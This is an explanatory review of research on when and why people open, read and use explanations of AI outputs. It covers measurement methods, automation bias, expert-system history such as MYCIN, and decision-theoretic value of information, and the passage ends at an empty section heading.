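# When People Consult Explanations of AI Outputs: Information-Seeking, Automation Bias and Time Pressure

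## What counts as consulting an explanation, and how is it measured?

An AI explanation is any account a system gives of why it produced an output, such as the factors that counted most, a written reason or a link to a source. Decision support systems (software that recommends or predicts while a person makes the final decision) have offered explanations since the expert systems of the 1970s, and chatbots now offer them to the public. The usual hope is that seeing the reason for an output will help people notice when the output is wrong. This requires people to look at the reason, and researchers have sometimes assumed that they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, reported that they had expected participants to read every explanation in detail, until their data showed otherwise.

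Suppose an emergency doctor must decide whether to admit a patient with a chest infection. The patient's electronic record shows a score of 8 out of 10 for the risk of getting worse, next to a button labelled "why?". *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar tool that hospitals used for patients with known or suspected COVID-19. It showed a deterioration level from 1 to 10 on the screen where emergency doctors record their decision to admit or discharge. A link there led to a page on how the developers had built and tested the model and where they had set the cut-offs. That page explained the model in general, whereas the button in the invented case explains one patient's score, which it could do in several ways.

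| Kind of explanation | What the doctor might see after pressing "why?" |
| --- | --- |
| Feature importance: a ranking of the inputs by how much each pushed the output up or down | Oxygen needs and breathing rate raised the score most; normal kidney function lowered it |
| Similar cases: past examples that resemble this one or shaped the model's output | Three earlier patients with comparable readings, two of whom went to intensive care |
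| Counterfactual: a change to the inputs that would have altered the output | With a breathing rate of 18 instead of 28, the score would have been 5 |
| Written rationale: a reason in ordinary prose | A short paragraph arguing that rising oxygen needs point to worsening pneumonia |
| Reasoning trace: the text a language model produces before its answer | A page in which the model goes through the chart, considers heart failure and settles on 8 |
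| Source link: a pointer to the underlying evidence | A link to this morning's blood results, or to the relevant guideline |

The reasoning trace is similar to the older inference trace, which records the steps a decision support system took to reach its conclusion. According to *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), explanations of why an option was adequate helped users more than inference traces did.

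### Opening, looking, reading, using

"Consulting" an explanation here means choosing to open it, look at it or read it. It does not imply understanding it or acting on it. Suppose the doctor presses the button to open the explanation, then looks at the list of factors. She reads it with comprehension if she takes in that the breathing rate contributed most to the score and understands what that means for this patient. She uses the content in her decision when she remembers that the patient had just walked in from the car park when the nurse counted his breaths, and discounts the score for that reason.

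Studies often treat these steps as one, although any of them can happen without the next. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a dashboard displayed two feature rankings, one for the individual patient and one for the model as a whole. When participants were asked which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, they looked at the rankings but were repeatedly unsure which one gave the answer.

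An explanation can also influence a decision just by being present. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier experiment with non-clinicians in which AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. So if people's decisions change after researchers add an explanation, that is poor evidence that anyone read it.

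### On demand or always visible

The "why?" button makes the explanation available on demand, whereas printing it under the score shows it to everyone. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, found both approaches across 58 user studies, with explanations presented automatically and additional information available on request. The difference matters a great deal for studying when people choose to consult an explanation, because only the button records an explicit choice.

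In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tested both on-request and automatic explanations in one experiment. Their tutoring software gave students hints on solving a type of logic problem. In one group, students had to click a button to find out why a hint had appeared, and 7 of 16 did so at least once. In the other group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint. Opening that page required no click, so the researchers had to use an eye tracker to measure whether students looked at it. Students looked at the page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds on its first few appearances and for 5 seconds or less by the fourth to sixth, a difference that a log of displayed pages would have missed.

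On-demand data have their own weakness, which is that the people who click select themselves. If the doctors who press "why?" decide better than those who do not, the explanation may have helped, or careful doctors may be the ones who press buttons. (Bahel and colleagues had also recruited only students with low scores for conscientiousness and for enjoyment of demanding thought, so 7 in 16 is no guide to students in general.)

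### What each measure captures

Click logs record whether someone opened an explanation. Hospitals already have similar logs. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes how an electronic health record logs who viewed which patient's record, what they did there and when. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, examined whether such logs could show primary care doctors opening alerts that did not interrupt their work, and what the doctors did next. A log cannot distinguish someone who read the explanation from someone who clicked by mistake. Click counts also need a denominator, such as the number of patients. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, which describes another COVID-19 score, reports 1,122 displays of patient lists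 containing scores over three weeks in 2020 and, separately, 3,374 displays of the score in reports on individual patients. Visits to these reports declined, but the score's developers pointed out that the hospital also had fewer COVID-19 patients, so the decline may not mean that interest waned.

Time on screen is easy to record, and researchers tend to treat it as a stand-in for looking or reading. Spillner and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Yet final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than twenty. A short dwell time may therefore reflect an efficient glance. But people may also have hurried through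 the easy cases, since these percentages are not adjusted for difficulty.

Reading time also depends on format, so comparing it across formats mostly measures how long each format takes to read. The same study presented feature importance in three ways. Compared with no explanation, coloured highlighting in the data table multiplied the time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written description by 4.0. In *Less or More* (2025), a test of explanations on very small devices, unstructured explanations delayed people's choices more than twice as much as structured ones.

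Eye tracking measures more directly whether people look at an explanation. Its basic unit is the fixation, a moment when the eyes stop scanning and hold one spot in sharp focus. Nagendran and colleagues put tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward and counted fixations on the patient mannequin, the monitor, the chart and the AI's screen, which showed four explanations at once. Because large objects attract gaze by accident, they also compared each region's share of gaze with the share expected by chance. The three most influential training cases drew 6.1 times the chance level and the feature-importance display 3.3 times. But the training cases were mostly text and the feature display mostly graphic, so the difference may be weak evidence of which the physicians found more interesting.

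Looking at an explanation also doesn't show that a person understood it, and it leaves less time for looking at other information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), staff planning nurses' shifts spent a median of 18.8% of their fixation time on the AI's advice when it appeared alone and 23.7% when it came with explanations. With explanations, they looked less at the shift plan itself. The researchers took this to mean that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. It could equally mean that the planners checked less than they should have, and gaze data alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

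Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured verification (checking an output against the underlying evidence) separately from acceptance. Clinically trained participants judged chest X-rays with AI advice, and half of them had a "View evidence" button that opened a card of cues about where on the image to look. The researchers counted how often gaze moved between the AI's output and the X-ray. They also logged zooming and opening the card, then combined those logs with the final answer to distinguish accepting advice after a check from accepting it without one. They treated the click measure as secondary because only half the participants had a card to open. The gaze measure also needs careful interpretation, since more switching can reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface. The results also depend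 on whether viewing time is measured in seconds or as a share of decision time. On trials where the AI was wrong, participants with the button looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds on average, against 4.26 without it, but the share of their decision time spent on the image was about the same.

Researchers can test whether people read an explanation by hiding an instruction in its text. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the plainly wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. A participant who follows such an instruction has almost certainly read the text, but one who doesn't may have skipped it, read only the first line, or read it all and refused to give a silly answer. The researchers later concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. The method is also hard to repeat, because participants who have found one planted instruction will look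 for more.

Think-aloud protocols, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, are the most direct way to study whether people understand and use an explanation. If the doctor says that the breathing rate is out of date, an observer learns something that clicks and eye fixations could not show. But as Nagendran and colleagues note, talking can change how people approach the task and adds to their mental load. The method also produces transcripts that someone must interpret, rather than numbers.

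Willingness to pay comes before all four steps and measures how much people want an explanation they have not yet seen. Hypothetical questions are a weak way to measure it. Rejected job applicants surveyed for *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) strongly desired explanations, but only a quarter said they would pay more than 20 Australian dollars for an ideal one. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a method that gives people a reason to answer truthfully, though it asked about subscriptions to AI assistants rather than explanations. Participants bid the most they would pay. If the bid is at least the provider's cost price, they buy at the cost price; otherwise, they don't buy. Someone who bids 6 when the cost price is 4 pays 4. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people who bid less than their true maximum save nothing and may miss a purchase they wanted to make.

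Even with real stakes, it is unclear exactly what people are paying for. In the investment game of *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), players paid an average of 1.774 game coins for AI advice with some form of explanation and 1.005 for advice with none. Players bought the advice and explanation together, so the difference of 0.77 coins is at best an indirect price for the explanation.

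Self-report, in which participants rate how useful, clear or trustworthy an explanation was, is the easiest measure to collect. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and found no consensus on what to measure or how to define it. Most papers in the field concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, which leaves out whether anyone opened the explanation. Participants give ratings after the event, and these may not match their behaviour, as Nagendran and colleagues found when they compared physicians' ratings with their gaze. Interaction logs can also differ from ratings. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), junior clinicians rated the explanatory displays especially highly, but the logs showed that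 senior clinicians hovered over risk curves and compared views more.

### Following the AI when it is right and when it is wrong

Researchers can observe the last step, use, only through people's decisions. They sort these decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its output.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
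| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Agreement with the advice is not enough to measure reliance, because a doctor who agrees with an AI score might have admitted the patient anyway. Many experiments therefore record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice, and analyze only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. Among these cases, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the fraction of wrong advice that users switch to, and under-reliance as the fraction of right advice that they don't switch to. By these measures, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study over-relied in 34% of the cases with wrong advice and under-relied in 52% of those with right advice.

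Asking people for a first answer makes reliance measurable, but it may also make them less willing to change their answers than they would be with an interface that didn't ask for one. The longer those participants had spent on their initial choice, the less likely they were to abandon it.

Switching is all or nothing, which suits a choice between admitting and discharging. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

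weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the patient's chance of needing intensive care at 20%. The tool estimates 60%, and she revises her figure to 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. If she had dropped to 10%, the weight would be −0.25. If her first estimate had been 60%, the formula would divide by zero.

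The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts any positive weight on an estimation question as reliance, and as over-reliance when taking the advice leaves the answer worse or no better. The weight also doesn't show her reasons. Suppose the tool's 60% rested on a breathing rate taken just after the patient walked from the car park. A doctor who had read the explanation might give the advice a weight near zero, but so might a doctor who never opened it and distrusts software.

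## What prompts people to ask for an explanation?

The doctor presses "why?" only if something gives her a reason to. Researchers at Stanford built an early version of that button in the 1970s as part of MYCIN, an expert system that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. As MYCIN worked through if-then rules that the team had gathered from specialists, it displayed questions about the patient, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

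Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed the rule behind the question. MYCIN had already established the organism's shape, its response to a standard stain and its need for oxygen. If the infection had not come from the hospital, those facts would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism. The HOW command showed where a fact had come from. The oxygen finding came from another rule. For the stain, the answer was "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

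According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN project, WHY began as a command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule so that he could debug the program. The team then realised that an English translation of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. They recalled that the need for explanations had seemed "immediately intuitive". But unlike a programmer who is debugging, a doctor with a patient to treat may have no suspicion that anything is wrong.

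Doctors said they wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 requirements for a medical advice program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, averaging 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, so the physicians cared more that a program could explain its advice than that it was always right. However, nearly half of them had no experience with computers, and 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. Many were describing a program they would like to have rather than one they had used. Being easy to learn and use averaged only 0.35, although effort later proved to matter a great deal.

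### What the expert-system studies found

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, noted that people explain things to each other throughout a consultation, but in early research they seldom asked computers for explanations, even when a person was secretly playing the computer. He suggested that computers had no reputation for explaining things well, and that talking to one was odd, which encouraged commands rather than questions. Most systems' explanations were also not much help. MYCIN's rules linked findings to conclusions but did not include the medical reasons for those links, so a doctor could not get them by typing WHY.

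Gilbert thought that people want an explanation when an expectation fails. They may have predicted something else, or taken for granted something that turns out to be false. But people who come to a system for advice often have made no prediction. In that case, he argued, they first try to explain the output to themselves, and they ask the system only if they can't or if they doubt their own explanation. On this account, even attentive users would seldom ask, because anyone who can think of a plausible reason has no need to. That reason may not be the one that produced the output.

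In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Dhaliwal complained that designers took the need for explanations for granted, without evidence that anyone used them or benefited from them. A series of experiments followed, many of them in finance. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed this research in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and identified three circumstances in which explanations matter to users: when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. An anomaly can be anything in the output that a user can't reconcile with what they know, including a correct conclusion that they lack the knowledge to follow. Gregor and Benbasat also found that people don't use explanations that take too much effort to get.

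In Dhaliwal's own experiment, 80 novices and experts used a system for financial analysis. Nah and Benbasat, who later adapted the system, describe how it worked in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (2004). Users played loan officers and rated the finances of an invented company using five years of its accounts. The system presented analyses based on the reasoning of six senior financial analysts, but left the final ratings to the user. Each conclusion came with three explanations. "Why" explained why the conclusion mattered, "How" explained how the system had reached it, and "Strategic" showed where it fit in the overall analysis.

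Dhaliwal's participants used the Why and How explanations significantly more than the Strategic ones. They also used explanations that came after a conclusion more than those that came before it. This makes sense if people ask for explanations because a result looks wrong, since they have to see the result first. (MYCIN's WHY command explained questions in the middle of a consultation, so it was of the less-used kind.) Greater use of the later explanations went with more accurate judgments but not with higher ratings of their usefulness, while greater use of the earlier ones went with higher ratings but not with more accurate judgments.

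The best evidence on how effort affects requests for explanations comes from Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*. It compared two financial-analysis systems that contained the same information, one with explanations reached through hypertext links and the other with explanations in conventional linear text. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. With links, both groups asked for significantly more of the "deep" explanations, which supplied background knowledge about the field, and made more accurate decisions. Because the content was the same, the difference in requests must have come from how people reached it. Low use of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that people don't want it, since they may want it but not enough to go looking for it.

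*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a 2001 field experiment in which 41 people used an operational system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when a problem required them to contribute to the solution themselves, and this effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided stage. This fits the production paradox, an older observation about online help that people are so intent on finishing the job that they won't stop to learn things that would help them finish it. That conflict disappears when they can't finish without specific knowledge from the explanation. People who used explanations more often also solved the problems better, although more diligent people might do both.

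Expertise seems to affect which types of explanation people want more than how many they want. In Dhaliwal's experiment, experts and novices used a similar proportion of the available explanations but chose different types. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) tested this with a working system and 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff). The junior staff used more definitions and more of the general explanations available while they were entering information. The senior staff were more likely to consult explanations of the recommendation afterwards, and they used more explanations of procedure. Mao's professionals likewise requested a higher share of How explanations than the students did. The juniors may have been trying to learn the subject, while their seniors were checking the method. A "why?" button that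 gives only one kind of explanation would suit only some of these users.

### What people do when the AI agrees with them

The drop-out study by Spillner and colleagues gives a closer view of how agreement affects attention, though its participants did not have to ask for explanations, because any explanation appeared with the AI's suggestion. The analysis covered 283 paid online participants. Each judged 15 students from records that included grades, family background and tuition debts, once before seeing the AI's suggestion and once after. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants received no feedback after each case. One group of 72 saw no explanation. The others saw feature importance as coloured highlighting (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a text (74). People were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the suggestion, just short of the AI's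 73%.

The hidden instruction that 87% of participants missed was in the explanation for the easiest student case in the set. Everyone who received it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them. They had little reason to read on, which the researchers suggest is why they didn't. But the researchers did not hide an instruction in any case where the AI disagreed with the participant, so the test cannot show whether people would read more carefully when that happens.

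In the timing data, participants spent 54% as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This estimate accounts for differences in participants' speed and in how hard each student was to judge. It held across all the formats, with no sign that having an explanation changed the proportion. Disagreement therefore slowed people down even when there was no explanation to read, so some of the extra time must have gone to other things, such as rereading the student's record or deciding whether to change their choice.

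Even if text slows all decisions by the same proportion, it adds more seconds where there is more to read. Suppose someone with no explanation spends 4 seconds on a disagreement and about 2 on an agreement. The text quadrupled decision times, so with it they would spend about 16 and 9 seconds. The disagreement would then take 7 seconds longer than the agreement instead of 2, and it seems likely that people spent part of that difference reading.

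When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The paper describes people as 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text, and 4.9 times as likely with a bar chart, as with no explanation. These figures are odds ratios, which sound much larger than the change in probability behind them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the paper's statistical model, the baseline odds of switching without an explanation are 0.574:

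baseline chance = 0.574 / (1 + 0.574) ≈ 36%

odds with a text = 0.574 × 6.54 ≈ 3.75

chance with a text = 3.75 / (1 + 3.75) ≈ 79%

By this calculation, a text made switching a little over twice as likely. The baseline is for people with no experience of AI, and the text had much less effect on those with some. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals for the odds ratio of 2.0 to 21.7 for the text and 1.2 to 20.7 for the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect.

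The two formats that took longest to read were thus also the most persuasive. If people had been reading carefully and judging the reasons, they should have switched much more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues broke the switching rates down by format and by experience with AI:

| Explanation and user | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
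| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

For people new to AI, the text was almost as convincing when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. Experienced users did better with a text, but they followed the advice at rates close to the study's overall averages of 48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. With bar charts, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, so the order of the formats may not be reliable. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the extra time helped people tell good advice from bad.

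### Wanting an explanation to exist

People say they value explanations highly. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of twenty uses of AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Reviewing parole was rated 5, and organising pictures was rated 2. Samples chosen to represent the American and British populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

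A further experiment varied how much was at stake in the same decision and whether the resource being allocated, such as a vaccine, was scarce. Participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when the resource was scarce. But when they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they preferred accuracy. This preference was strongest in the high-stakes, scarce-resource cases, where they had also most wanted explanations.

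Nussberger and colleagues say they measured attitudes rather than choices, and they asked about a property of the system. People can want a parole system to be explainable without intending to read its explanations, much as they want a lift to have an emergency phone. They may expect a lawyer or a regulator to read them. Many of the survey examples also invite respondents to imagine being subject to a decision, whereas Spillner and colleagues' participants were paid to judge strangers. So the surveys and the behaviour don't contradict each other. The surveys are a reason to make explanations available, but they are a poor guide to how many people will open one. So is the ranking by Teach and Shortliffe's physicians, who put explanation first among the things a program should be able to do.

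### Is disagreement a good reason to look?

Nobody can read every explanation, so it seems sensible for users to choose the ones for outputs they disagree with. If there are only two possible answers, a disagreement means that either the user or the AI is wrong. An explanation can also most obviously change what the user does when they disagree with the AI, and formal theories of decision-making value information for its potential to change what people do.

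The trouble is that two parties can agree and both be wrong. Take 100 cases with error rates close to those in the drop-out study, so that the person alone is wrong in 35 and the AI in 27. If their errors are unrelated, the cases divide up roughly like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 47 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 26 | 9 |

Someone who reads explanations only after disagreeing with the AI will read 44 of them, covering 18 of the AI's 27 errors. The other 9 errors are among the 56 cases in which the person and the AI agree. That is about one in six of those cases, so agreement makes an error less likely but is far from proof that the AI is right.

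In practice, the person's errors and the AI's may well be related. If a student with excellent grades leaves for private reasons, any person or model that relies on grades will predict wrongly. The more the errors overlap, the worse disagreement works as a trigger for reading explanations. At the extreme, if the person also makes all 27 of the AI's errors, the two disagree in only 8 cases, and the AI is right in all of them. Reading the explanations in those 8 cases could correct the person's mistakes but would not reveal any of the AI's.

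The emergency doctor could easily make this mistake. Suppose she sees the fast breathing rate on the chart and decides that the patient is seriously ill. The score of 8 out of 10 matches her judgment, so she doesn't press "why?". But her judgment and the score are both based on the same misleading number. The explanation would have pointed her to the breathing rate, and she might have remembered the patient's walk from the car park. A list of factors that matched her own reasoning could just as well have made her more confident, though.

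Disagreement also requires the user to have an opinion. Spillner and colleagues made people record one before they saw the AI's suggestion, a step that many real systems don't include. The researchers expect the same pattern wherever people form a quick impression first, but this analysis did not include anyone who saw the suggestion straight away. A junior doctor with no view of the case can't disagree with the score, so she would need another reason to look at the explanation, such as a wish to learn. She is also the person least able to spot a bad score on her own.

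Dhaliwal found that people used the most explanations when they moderately agreed with the system, and the fewest when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all. So even among people with firm opinions, more disagreement does not always mean more reading. The direction of cause is uncertain, because reading an explanation can change how much someone agrees. But someone who thinks the output is absurd may dismiss the system and see no point in finding out how it reached that output. The drop-out study could not have detected this pattern, because its participants could only agree or disagree. If the pattern holds for newer systems, a doctor who is certain that her patient is well enough to go home may ignore the score of 8 without opening the explanation, even when the score is right.

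## How do theories of information value explain the choice?

A doctor who is certain that her patient can go home may not open the explanation because nothing in it would change what she does. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected payoff of deciding with it minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. If the doctor would make the same decision whatever the explanation contained, the two payoffs are equal and the explanation is worth nothing to her, however accurate it is.

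Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that people making a decision care about the consequences of events as well as their probabilities. Communications engineers measured information only by how improbable a message was. By that measure, Howard pointed out, news that you have lost everything on the stock market is as informative as news that supper is whale steak, if the two were equally likely. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

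Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. If the company knows only this, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 0.281. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Knowing its own costs would raise the company's expected profit to 0.292, and knowing the rival bid would raise it to 0.563. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, although its range is only twice as wide, because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. Knowing its own costs doesn't show whether it will win. Howard used the value of the clairvoyant's information as an upper limit on what anyone should pay for a partial or unreliable source.

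### The same explanation, worth 0 or 15

Suppose a loan officer must approve or decline an application. If she approves it, the bank gains 100 if the borrower repays and loses 100 otherwise. If she declines it, the bank gains nothing. She should therefore approve only if the chance of repayment is above 50%. The AI rates the applicant "high risk". She hasn't seen the credit file, and the cause of the rating is equally likely to be an employment gap or missed payments. She could find out which by reading an explanation.

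If the cause is the gap, the chance of repayment is 0.45. If it is missed payments, the chance is 0.35. The expected payoffs from approving are:

gap: 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10

missed payments: 0.35 × 100 − 0.65 × 100 = −30

She declines either way, so the explanation is worth 0.

Now suppose the applicant has told her that he left work for a year to train as an electrician. This is private information, a relevant fact available to the user but not to the AI. It raises the chance of repayment to 0.70 if the gap caused the rating, and leaves it at 0.35 if missed payments did. Approving is now worth +40 in the first case and −30 in the second.

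approving without reading: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−30) = 5

reading, then approving only if the cause is the gap: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20

value of the explanation: 20 − 5 = 15

The explanation has the same wording in both versions. It became valuable because of what the officer already knew, so nobody could have found its value by studying the explanation alone. It is also worth reading for a slightly surprising reason. Without it, she would overrule the AI and approve the loan, since 5 is better than 0. Reading changes her decision only when the cause turns out to be missed payments, in which case she goes back to the AI's recommendation. (The next section describes experiments on whether people notice this kind of value in loan decisions.)

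### A simple rule for checking

Users can rarely list everything an explanation might contain and attach a probability to each possibility. A rougher rule is to read the explanation if

p × d × L > c

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the explanation would expose the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of reading. Take d = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 2. If the user thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reading brings an expected gain of 0.10 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, which is more than it costs. If she thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, the gain is 1.5 and she should skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of about 6.7%.

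The rule helps explain why disagreement prompts people to read explanations. In the earlier illustration of 100 cases, the AI was wrong in 41% of the cases where the person disagreed with it and 16% of those where they agreed. With the same d and L, reading gains about 12.3 after a disagreement and 4.8 after an agreement. If the effort of reading counts as 2 on the same scale, the person should read in both cases, but if it counts as 8, they should read only after disagreeing. A person who ignores explanations whenever the AI agrees with them may be sensibly saving effort, or may be treating agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

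The rule leaves out the harm that reading an explanation can do. Suppose an explanation sometimes looks so odd that the user overturns a correct output, and that this also costs 100. With p = 0.10, reading gained 3 and cost 2, for a net gain of 1. The AI is right in the other 90% of cases, and overturning just 1 in 90 of those correct outputs because of the explanation would cancel that gain. An explanation can also lead her to accept a wrong output that she would have rejected, as seems to have happened to some of Spillner and colleagues' participants.

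An ideal reasoner would not have this problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that information can't have negative value for someone who uses it optimally, because they could always ignore it. Real people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. Even for an ideal reasoner, the guarantee holds only on average. In a follow-up paper on his bidding example, Howard calculated that learning its own costs would make no difference to the company's profit with probability 19/32 and would leave it worse off with probability 7/32. Similarly, a user who was misled by one explanation can't conclude from that alone that reading explanations is a mistake.

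The rule also leaves out what the user learns for later. If the emergency doctor learns from one explanation that the score treats every breathing rate as a resting rate, she can use that knowledge with every patient who has just walked in. If an explanation's benefit today is 1.5 and the burden of reading it is 2, it is still worth reading if its future benefit is more than 0.5. The rule ignores other ways to check too, such as the chart, which may expose the same error faster.

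Finally, p is the user's belief about how often the AI is wrong, and that belief can be mistaken. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the user thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, she will skip explanations that were worth reading, although skipping them is reasonable given what she believes. Later sections discuss trust and deadlines, which plausibly make people consult explanations less by lowering p and raising c, respectively.

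### Do people behave as if they weigh costs and benefits?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers blamed biases built into human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies had taken about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a paragraph of reasons, reading the paragraph may be as much work as reading the passage.

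Their participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. The main findings were:

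| What the researchers changed | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- |
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with no explanation | Rose |
| Added a highlighted route to easy or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted route to hard mazes | Fell |
| Highlighted the route instead of writing it out, on medium or hard mazes | Fell |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer, on hard mazes | Fell |

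Most of these results fit the rule. On an easy maze, people can check the AI's answer at a glance, so a highlighted route saves them little effort. On a hard one, following the route takes far less effort than searching 2,500 squares. Written directions are slow to follow, and participants who got them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as participants who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. In this version, d was close to 1 and c was close to 0.

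The researchers also predicted that highlighting would help on medium mazes, but it didn't. They later suggested that those mazes were not hard enough, which may be true, but the theory did not specify in advance how hard a maze had to be, so the result is a mild failure for the theory. They also expected people who enjoy demanding thought to respond differently to explanations on the hard mazes, but found no clear evidence of this.

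These experiments measured over-reliance but not whether people consulted anything, since the routes were always on the screen. Highlighting may have led more people to decide that the route was worth checking, as the theory holds, or the same number may have tried to check it and more succeeded because a highlighted line is easier to follow. The payment experiment is better evidence of a choice. A larger bonus doesn't make a route easier to check, so participants must have put in more effort to earn it.

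The fifth experiment measured how much reward participants would give up for an explanation. After practising with the AI, they chose repeatedly between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only a suggestion, and a maze that paid less but also came with an explanation. The reward for the second option started at 50 credits, fell each time a participant chose it and rose each time they turned it down. After five choices, it was close to the amount at which they found the two options equally attractive. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted routes than for written ones, and about 17 more for highlighted routes on medium mazes than on easy mazes. Unlike in the investment game described earlier, both options included the same advice, so participants gave up these credits for the explanation alone. The amounts were small, since 19 credits on the medium mazes were worth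 about 2 cents.

A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because the AI's answer is proved right if the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A feature ranking offers no such proof. The doctor may learn that breathing rate raised the score most and still not know whether 8 is correct. In the rule, d may therefore be small for such an explanation, even if it takes little time to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations were better than those of real systems and that they had not tested the theory where mistakes are serious.

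### How much could an explanation add?

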